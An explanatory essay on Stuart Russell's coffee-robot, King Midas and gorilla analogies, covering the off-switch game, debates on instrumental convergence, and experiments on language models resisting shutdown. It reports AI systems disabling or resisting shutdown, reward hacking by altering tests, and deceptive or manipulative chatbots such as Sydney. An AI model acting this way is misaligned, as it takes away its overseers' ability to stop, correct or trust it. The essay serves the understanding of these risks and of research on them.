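# Stuart Russell's coffee robot, King Midas and gorilla analogies for AI risk

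## The three analogies and where Russell has used them

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who uses three analogies to explain the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI): a robot sent for coffee, King Midas, and gorillas. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,300 universities have used. He also founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches how to keep AI systems under human control.

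The coffee robot's only instruction is to fetch the coffee. It works out that it will fail if someone switches it off, so it disables its off-switch. Russell sums up this reasoning as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and he gets exactly that. His food, drink and relatives also turn to gold, and he starves.

A few million years ago, the gorillas' ancestors also gave rise to the human line, which became more intelligent. What happens to gorillas now depends largely on what humans do. Russell asks whether people could end up in the same position relative to machines much smarter than themselves.

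### The standard model

The coffee robot and King Midas analogies both depend on what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a phrase he borrowed from physics. He described the model to the US Senate in July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. In this model, people supply a machine's objectives, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve them. For example, a programmer defines checkmate and the chess program searches for moves that lead to it, or a driver enters a destination and the navigation app finds a route. Control theory, statistics, operations research and economics all use the same model.

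In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell grants that the model has been increasingly successful but argues that it will become untenable as AI moves into the real world, because people find it hard to specify an objective completely and correctly. The definition is also broader than the chess example suggests. According to slides for the final lecture of a Berkeley AI course in spring 2021, the machine need not contain any explicit statement of its objective, and the "agent" can be an entire distributed system. A company's recommendation software, spread over thousands of servers, would count as an agent.

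Misalignment means that a machine's objective, or what the machine does in pursuit of it, differs from what people want. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with some other goal. Having money is an instrumental goal for most people, and staying switched on is one for the coffee robot. Nobody has to program in an instrumental goal, because it follows from the main objective if the system is competent enough to see what would get in the way.

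Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not fit this picture well, as Russell admits. Their developers first train them to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people rate highly. Russell told the Senate that such systems may acquire human goals during training and that nobody can currently find out which ones. He considers this worse than the Midas case, because Midas at least knew what he had wished for.

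### From an online comment to the textbook

Russell used the Midas analogy in November 2014 in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Edge.org, an online salon for scientists and writers, had published Lanier's essay and invited replies. Lanier compared talk of machines taking over to a religion and called it a distraction from practical harms. Russell lists Midas third, after the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice, and draws one moral from all of them: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

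The same reply already contained the argument behind the coffee robot. Russell wrote that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire resources, because doing so helps it succeed in its assigned task. He credited the substantial arguments to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher. Russell later added the robot example, which made the argument easier to repeat.

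In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article for *Scientific American*, Russell addresses the obvious objection that we can just switch the machines off. He replies that people who say this assume a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to have thought of that.

The gorilla analogy appears in *Defining Intelligence* (February 2017), again on Edge. Russell recalls how he saw the problem of control in 1994, when he imagined being a gorilla and asked whether his ancestors should have produced humans. He says that analogies with gorillas, or with superior aliens, "are not exact", because gorillas did not consciously design humans. Popular versions tend to leave out this qualification. The comparison worried him, but he says that in 1994 he had no good understanding of exactly why people would fail to keep control.

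Later that year, Russell used all three analogies in a single argument in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). In the first, gorillas hold a meeting about whether producing humans was a good idea and conclude that it was terrible. Russell says that if we had only this queasy feeling to go on, the only remedy would be to stop doing AI, which he, as an AI researcher, refuses to accept. So he asks what exactly the problem is. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, and adds that King Midas could have said the same.

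Russell then presents the coffee robot analogy as the machine's train of thought, ending with a robot that disables its off switch and probably tasers the other customers in Starbucks. He calls it the one thing to remember from the talk and tells the audience to repeat it three times a day. He also says it is the plot of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where the computer HAL has a mission that conflicts with what the crew want.

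The talk ends by proposing machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. All three analogies are meant to make an audience want this change. Russell offers them as arguments against the standard model, not as forecasts about any particular machine.

*Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers, presents the analogies in the same order as the talk, with gorillas on page 132, Midas on page 137 and coffee on pages 140 and 141. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called the book important partly "as an artifact", a sign that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Russell returned to the off-switch in an October 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. The coffee robot answers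 the objection that "we can always just switch it off", which he describes there as perhaps the most common response he gets from AI researchers.

The opening chapter of the textbook's fourth edition, published in 2020, introduces the gorilla problem and the King Midas problem by name. It is unconfirmed whether the coffee robot also appears in the book. The Berkeley slides from the following spring also pair the standard model with King Midas, and include the point that smarter AI makes the outcome worse.

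### The Reith Lectures

Russell gave the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks by a leading thinker. He gave four lectures, in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle. The first was about the prospect of general-purpose AI, the second about autonomous weapons, the third about work and the economy, and the last about how to design machines that stay beneficial.

Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) is an independent account by a reviewer who sat in the London audience. It mentions none of the three analogies, so it doesn't confirm that Russell used them in the lectures. It does report the claim that the Midas analogy illustrates, that a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective puts people into a conflict they will lose, and it lists the three design principles from the TED talk. To illustrate the danger, the reviewer uses an example from Bostrom, who was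 also in the room, of a machine that is told to make paperclips and takes the Earth apart for material.

The Prospect reviewer is respectful but not fully persuaded. He or she credits Russell with steering a careful path between optimism and doom, but quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who finds it illogical that a machine could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and still wreak havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. The reviewer does not say Pinker is right, but thinks his objection makes it necessary to ask what "intelligence" means, and doubts that anyone knows what general-purpose intelligence would be. A machine with every human ability might need something like a whole human mind, including feelings. This challenges all three analogies, because they assume that competence is possible without concern for people. The review records no questions or objections from the audience,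 so the wider audience's response is unknown.

### The Senate

On 25 July 2023 Russell testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he names the King Midas problem as the core of his research but mentions neither the coffee robot nor the gorillas. His own centre's transcript, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation*, has slightly different wording but also includes only the King Midas analogy of the three.

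The longer written testimony leaves out the same two analogies. It makes the coffee point directly, saying that more intelligent systems can "preempt human interference", acquire resources and deceive people to achieve a given objective. Instead of gorillas, it uses aliens. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control, and Russell compared the response to humanity sending an out-of-office reply to an alien civilisation that had emailed to say it would arrive in 50 years. He also wrote that food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches face far more regulation than AI systems do.

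Russell's example of a Midas problem was social media. He told the senators that companies trained their algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users and polarising societies. He presented this second claim as a finding, but in the written version he says that theoretical analysis and simulations suggest it, and that platform secrecy has prevented the large-scale experiments that would test it.

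No senator discussed the Midas analogy. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, brought up the email story almost at once, saying that the email was really a siren and that people had to be back in the office to answer it. He also cited a story from the written testimony about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Both stories are about complacency and don't explain why a machine would do harm.

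The other senators who asked questions focused on different subjects. Josh Hawley asked about corporate control, Taiwanese chips and underpaid workers in Kenya; Amy Klobuchar about elections and scams; and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians. Klobuchar also asked why researchers need data from social media platforms, and Russell answered that recommendation systems can shift public opinion without anyone intending it. He uses the same example to illustrate the Midas analogy, but he did not mention Midas in this answer.

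Blumenthal came closest to the coffee robot analogy in his opening remarks, before Russell spoke, when he listed among the dangers a device "programmed to resist any turning off". In Russell's argument, the robot resists because it was told to get coffee, without anyone programming it to resist. A listener who misses this difference will look for someone with bad intentions or for a line of code to ban.

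Russell's practical request was better received. He wanted the law to require providers to build in a "demonstrably effective" way to terminate a system and all its copies, and to use it if, for example, the system starts replicating itself. Blumenthal raised this proposal specifically, noted that Microsoft called the same idea "safety brakes", and asked whether legislation should require it. Amodei said it made a lot of sense.

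Russell repeated much of this on 6 December 2023 in a *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". The passage on Midas and on preempting interference is nearly word for word the one from July. The statement drops the aliens and the sandwiches, and again leaves out the coffee robot and the gorillas. Russell also made his demand for an off-switch more specific. He wrote that every copy of an open-source system, meaning one that anyone can download and run, should register itself and carry termination code that a regulator can activate.

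| Date | Occasion | Audience | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2014 | Comment on Edge.org | Scientists and writers | Midas |
| Feb 2017 | *Defining Intelligence*, Edge.org | Scientists and writers | Gorillas |
| 2017 | TED talk | General public | All three |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible* | General readers | All three |
| 2020 | Textbook, fourth edition | Students | Gorillas, Midas; coffee unconfirmed |
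| 2021 | Reith Lectures | Radio listeners | None confirmed |
| July 2023 | Senate hearing | Legislators | Midas; also the aliens' email and, in writing only, sandwiches |
| Dec 2023 | Senate forum | Legislators | Midas |

Russell uses the King Midas analogy nearly everywhere. The coffee robot, which he told a TED audience to remember above everything else, is missing from both of his Senate submissions. He may have thought a joke about Starbucks wrong for the setting, but leaving it out was a loss because the analogy bears directly on what he was asking for. A law can oblige a company to install an off-switch, but the switch helps only if the machine doesn't interfere with it, and the coffee argument is a reason to think that a capable machine with a fixed objective would.

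## The coffee robot and the off-switch

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. On pages 140 and 141 of *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell explains why that option may not be available. If a machine told to fetch coffee is intelligent enough to foresee that it will fail if switched off, it acquires the subgoal of disabling the switch. Russell says the same holds for curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi and almost any other definite objective.

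Russell calls Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which orders a robot to protect its own existence, "completely unnecessary" because self-preservation follows from the objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits this point to Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that even a robot with no preference between life and death must avoid death if death would stop it reaching its goal. Bostrom later listed self-preservation among goals that would help achieve almost any other goal.

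### What the argument takes for granted

Russell states only one condition, that the machine is sufficiently intelligent, but the argument requires more. The machine has to plan ahead, know that someone might switch it off, and be able to prevent this without setting back its objective too much. Its objective also has to give no weight to obeying the person who wants it off. A dishwasher has a fixed job and an off-switch but doesn't resist being switched off, because it doesn't plan, doesn't know about the switch and has no way to stop anyone from using it.

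An example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and everything else is worth 0. There is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and disabling the switch subtracts 0.01, perhaps because it takes time.

- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.90.
- Disabling it is worth 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

So the robot disables the switch. It will do so whenever the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value of the task, is greater than the value it loses by interfering. It would leave the switch alone if the chance of shutdown were 0.005, or if its designers took 0.2 off its score for tampering, since 0.79 is less than 0.90. Much of the disagreement about the coffee robot is about these numbers.

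The logician Moshe Vardi proposed telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch. Russell replies that the robot could obey this rule and still make sure nobody reached the switch, for example by surrounding it with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such rules to tax law. People have tried for thousands of years to write tax law without loopholes, and anyone clever enough who wants to avoid tax still finds one. He would rather remove the robot's incentive to avoid being switched off than write rules against it.

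### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues modelled this remedy as a game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It moves first, and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide whether to let it continue.

In the book's version, a robot personal assistant called Robbie could book an expensive hotel for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely.

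- If Robbie books at once, the expected value is the average, +10.
- If Robbie switches himself off, the value is 0.
- If Robbie waits, there is a 40% chance that Harriet dislikes the plan and stops him, which is worth 0. There is a 60% chance that she likes it, and then it is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Waiting beats acting by 8, the expected harm that Harriet's veto prevents (a 40% chance of a loss averaging 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human chooses rationally, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Even a very confident robot gains a little, because Harriet's decision is free information about what she wants, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

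If Robbie is sure that the hotel is worth +10, he gains nothing by asking Harriet, because booking at once and waiting for her to agree both give 10. Any drawback to asking, or any chance that she will wrongly say no, then makes going ahead without her the better choice. A robot with a fixed objective has this certainty from the start, so the coffee robot gains nothing by consulting its owner.

The result also depends on how reliably Harriet makes the right decision. Suppose she makes the wrong one with probability *e*, stopping good plans and approving bad ones. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. That is more than 10 only if *e* is below about 0.31, so if she is wrong one time in three, Robbie does better by ignoring her. Sometimes people would want this. In the original paper's example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool, and people wouldn't want the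 toddler to be able to switch it off. But the robot has to estimate how often the human is wrong, and that estimate could be wrong too.

The paper uses a different model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) consider the earlier paper's assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic. They worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and human irrationality, and found that it depends on just five statistics.

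Russell himself raises a further problem. Robbie learns about Harriet by watching her, so he becomes more certain over time and defers to her less. This is harmless if he ends up right. But suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents and Robbie has only ever considered values between 25 and 75 cents. He will become sure that the answer is 25, and then act like the old fixed-objective machine with the wrong objective. Russell's solution is never to rule out any preference that a person might have, including ones nobody has thought of. Russell wrote in 2019 that he knew of no working robots of this kind. Making sure the right objective is among the possibilities is easier than writing it down, but nobody has shown how to guarantee it.

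### The debate with LeCun and Zador

In 2019 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published the article "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence doesn't produce such a drive "any more than horns do". Russell and others debated this with them online, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

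Russell answered with a toy decision problem in which an agent gets its only reward from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best strategy for getting coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody has programmed in hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and it holds provided that pressing the button carries no penalty. With the penalty of 0.01 used above, the agent would not press the button if the chance of shutdown was below 1%.

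LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. He said that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He added that competent designers would keep a way to add more safeguards later, that machines are physically vulnerable, and that a specialised machine built to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power. He said that a car without brakes would kill people, but nobody builds one. Zador questioned whether attacking the human is optimal. He argued that people will retaliate unless the robot is all-powerful, so it takes a large risk for a small gain.

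In the small example, Zador thinks the 0.01 deducted for interfering is far too low, and LeCun thinks any sane designer would include a penalty for it. LeCun is right that a robot sent for one cup has no reason to survive afterwards, though a robot told to run the café would have a reason every day. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its switch and leave people alone. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent. On safeguards, he pointed out that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, which is the King Midas problem.

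Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people can fix misaligned objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. Turner was harsher, writing in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought both sides should have debated how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy.

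### Whether instrumental goals follow by default

Turner had already worked on that problem with Smith and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and showed that in many simple environments, the best strategy for most possible objectives keeps more power. Their proof covers agents that have found the best possible strategy, and they left extending it to trained systems for later work.

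Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom conflates the claim that survival or wealth would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue survival or wealth. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his own goals, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. In a one-off choice between any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even when one of them is survival.

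Gallow does find some biases when Sia makes a series of choices. She tends to leave less to chance, keep her existing desires and choose paths that offer more choices later. None of these amounts to a general drive to survive. A preference for more choices can lead Sia to play Russian roulette if each round she survives brings another choice. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

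This weakens the claim about *any* objective more than it weakens the coffee robot example. Sia might want anything, including her own destruction, but people choose the coffee robot's objective, and almost every job they would give a machine requires it to be running. In a similar example from Gallow, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. He says that hoarding resources or improving her own mind would delay the milk, which seems right. But she would still need to stay on to deliver it, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

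Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and defends part of the thesis. His most obvious case is Russell's coffee line. If a surviving agent could do nothing and let events go as they would have gone had it died, survival adds options and takes none away, so an agent that maximises expected value can't do worse by surviving. But Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. He expects the thesis to predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, and less about one surrounded by rivals, where seizing power is risky. This supports Zador's point about retaliation, but only while the robot is weak enough for retaliation to work.

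Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem deals more directly with the off-switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains the theorem and criticises its use in arguments for existential risk. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely to be pressed. He proves that, under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects better results from staying on. Most of the conditions are standard assumptions about rational choice, such as consistent preferences. But one is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. This is a formal version of the assumption that the coffee robot gives no weight to obeying.

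Thorstad notes that this condition doesn't hold in some natural solutions. His dog wants to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when asked. A machine could likewise want both to fetch coffee and to stop when told. Thorstad adds that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so showing that survival helps with one of them doesn't show that it helps on balance. Both points are sound, but they apply to a machine that someone has successfully designed to care about being told to stop, and Russell's argument is about what happens if nobody does this.

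Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute a related claim, that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue it, because it no longer has that goal. Gallow came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, because an agent deciding whether to change judges the results by the desires it has now. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the coffee robot's reasoning still holds, because the robot still wants the coffee when it decides what to do about the switch.

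### Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

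The rival explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous, because they gave the models a task to finish without clearly indicating that the shutdown mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions made clear what complying involved. This is good evidence that confusion explains much of the effect. But according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), most models resisted more when Schlatter's team moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt. That result is harder to explain as confusion, because models are supposed to give the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, more weight than a user's message.

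Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, dealt with part of the ambiguity in *ShutdownMod* by letting models check whether a stop request came from the authorised operator. They inserted stop requests into records of work in progress and ran 63,000 trials on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of trials in all three settings.

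The researchers also ran a smaller test without the check, and another in which they hid fake stop requests in the data the models were working on and counted stopping as a mistake.

| Model | Didn't comply, request verifiable | Didn't comply, request not verifiable | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
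| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

*All figures are from Biyani and colleagues, on Terminal-Bench 2.*

For most models, doubt about who was asking made a large difference, which again favours the ambiguity explanation. But ambiguity doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of those in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on which of the three settings was used, the stated reason was that the task should come first. This is the coffee robot's reasoning, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

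These low rates are encouraging, but they measure only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request. The coffee robot acts before anyone tries to switch it off. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score on their test.

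## The King Midas and gorilla problems

The coffee robot has a harmless objective and becomes dangerous only because of how it pursues that objective. In the King Midas problem, the objective itself is wrong. The machine achieves what people asked for, but they left out something they care about.

Russell traces the problem to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician he quoted in his TED talk. By 1960 Wiener had concluded that people cannot define their true purposes completely and correctly. He cited Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who tells a broom to fetch water but doesn't say how much and doesn't know how to make it stop. In *God and Golem* (1964), Wiener explained that such mistakes had so far done little damage because machines were too limited to carry a bad instruction very far. He wrote that "human impotence has shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly".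 In *Human Compatible* (p. 137), Russell concludes that the standard model "is destined to fail" because it requires people to do what Wiener thought impossible.

### What happens to the things left out

Russell writes on pages 139 and 140 that if an objective omits something people care about, the best way to achieve the objective will often push the omitted thing to an extreme. He had put this more mathematically in his 2014 reply on Edge.org, where he wrote that if a machine optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values.

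To see why, suppose a passenger is travelling by car to an airport 30 miles away and cares about both time and danger. The journey takes 1,800/*v* minutes at *v* miles per hour. Suppose the passenger considers the danger at that speed as bad as *v*²/240 extra minutes on the road.

- At 60 mph the journey takes 30 minutes and the danger counts for 15, which makes 45. No other speed gives a lower total.
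- At 180 mph the journey takes 10 minutes and the danger counts for 135, which makes 145.

A car whose only objective is to minimise travel time will drive at its top speed, say 180 mph. It will speed up from 179 to 180 mph even though this saves only about three seconds, because its objective gives no weight to danger.

Russell uses a trip to the airport to show how hard it is to repair an objective one rule at a time, because each new rule prevents one failure but leaves others possible. If the passenger tells a self-driving car to get there "as fast as possible", it reaches 180 mph and the passenger goes to prison. If the passenger adds that the car must keep to the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to stay at the limit. It may also push other cars aside at the terminal to gain a few seconds.

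Real engineers have made the opposite mistake. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that most people would say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But very safe cars go too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, Sadigh has often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

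Russell accepts that patching eventually works for cars, and that with enough rules added, the car drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Driving is a simple task with local effects, and engineers can find most failures in simulators or with a test driver ready to take over. He thinks the method fails for a superintelligent system with global reach, because nobody can simulate the world or try again. In his example, a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

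The cancer example shows the mechanism clearly, but it requires a machine that can do this to everyone before anybody intervenes. In a subtler example from Russell, a less powerful machine is told to reduce energy use and might gradually persuade people to have fewer children. People might not notice anything to fix, because the machine would have changed what they wanted.

### Would an intelligent machine know what was meant?

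One objection is that a machine clever enough to cure cancer should know that people don't want tumours. Steven Pinker, whose objection came up in the review of the Reith Lectures, argues that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, not an extra feature that engineers might forget to install. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had given it would also understand the problems it was causing them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly doubted in *The New York Times* in 2019 that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack common sense.

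Russell replies that the machine may understand that people are upset, but under the standard model nothing makes it care about goals that nobody gave it. People can also understand a goal without sharing it. A con artist, for example, needs to understand what the victim wants in order to take the victim's money.

This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone would prevent the disaster. But Pinker and Brooks are right that understanding makes a remedy possible, and Russell says their remarks contain useful clues. Ignoring obvious human distress seems stupid to us because we care what other people want and know that we don't fully understand it. Russell wants to build both traits into machines.

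Russell told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, how such a machine would respond to Midas. He said a request is "evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth". The machine would ask Midas whether he really meant his food, drink and relatives to turn to gold too, then suggest that he point at particular objects and say a magic word.

A current chatbot would probably raise the same concerns. This weakens versions of the story in which the danger comes from a careless request. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an excerpt from the AI researcher Toby Walsh's book *God AI*, for example, presents the wish as a poorly thought-out prompt to an advanced AI. A system that interprets prompts sensibly would avoid many of these disasters. But developers also express wishes when they decide what to reward during training, and interpreting prompts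 sensibly doesn't correct a mistake made at that stage.

### Language models and reward hacking

Unlike Midas, who chose his wish, developers don't write a language model's goals by hand. In his 2023 testimony Russell said of these models that "we don't even know what their objectives are". He explained that people write for a purpose, such as winning an argument, gaining public office or persuading someone to marry them. A model that learns to imitate their choice of words may also acquire their purposes, and the conversation may determine which one is active. Russell's example was "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which told the journalist Kevin Roose over several pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

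Russell's explanation of Sydney is plausible, but he could not inspect the model to check it. It also describes a different problem from the Midas problem, since nobody at Microsoft asked for a chatbot that would try to break up marriages.

The later stage of training, when developers reward good answers, fits the analogy better. The reward depends on something measurable, such as a person's rating or whether a program passes its tests, and that measure can leave out what the developers care about. A model that alters the tests so that a broken program passes can score as well as one that fixes the program. Scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

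A model that alters the tests may have correctly inferred that the developer wanted a working program, but its score depends only on the tests, so this inference gives it no reason to fix the program. In his reply to Pinker, Russell describes the same gap between understanding a wish and acting on it.

Something similar seems to have happened at YouTube, where the measure was viewing time. According to Quanta Magazine, computer scientists and users noticed the recommendations becoming more extreme. One researcher found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. After she watched footage of Donald Trump's campaign rallies, YouTube recommended white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. The engineers probably didn't intend this, but a measure of viewing time didn't penalize it. The examples come from one researcher, so they don't show how common the pattern was.

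Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training models on human ratings, thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Russell similarly thinks that patching the airport car works as long as people can see what went wrong and try again.

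### Russell's regret about the word "alignment"

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an October interview with The Information, titled *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

Russell also said he regretted the word "alignment", which he said he had first used in 2014, according to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He now thinks the word leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with humans and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also objects to treating alignment as a job that developers finish once before leaving the system to run by itself.

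Russell then retold the Midas story and repeated his case against the standard model. He added that the model had worked in the laboratory because a robot there could do little more than go to the lift and greet a visitor.

*Human Compatible* gives a failure of "value alignment" as the technical name for what happened to Midas, so Russell is regretting his own explanation. People had misread it before. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he denies that anyone he knows in the field wants to put a single universal set of human values into a machine.

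Russell uses the Midas story to argue that no wording of the wish would have been good enough, and that a machine should therefore never treat a wish as the complete truth about what someone wants. Listeners could easily misread this story too, and conclude that Midas should have worded his wish more carefully.

### The gorilla problem

Russell defines the gorilla problem on page 132 as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. Gorillas have kept neither, and he writes that their species has essentially "no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

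The worry is much older than computers. In 1847 Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, complained about mechanical calculators and wondered whether improved ones might plan how to fix their own defects. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that banned machines after a civil war. Opponents of the machines feared that people would come to rank beside machines as animals rank beside people, which is almost Russell's comparison. Turing referred to *Erewhon* in his 1951 warning about machines taking control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that human fate would similarly depend on a superintelligent machine.

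Gorillas did not design humans, which is the clearest difference between their situation and ours with AI. Their ancestors never chose what humans would want, tested an early version or had the option of stopping. People can do all three with AI, which is a reason to expect a better outcome. How much this helps depends on how much control the designers have. A chess programmer decides exactly what counts as winning, but language model developers choose the training and then have to find out what it produced.

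The gorilla comparison is more convincing about motive. People threaten gorillas mostly by clearing forests for other purposes, without wishing to rule over them, so the analogy can apply to machines that have no drive to dominate.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea of ranking intelligence. He says that it has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and says it makes no sense to ask whether Google's search engine is more intelligent than AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. But on page 148 he points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans could not be called smarter than chimpanzees either, yet this does not protect chimpanzees from humans.

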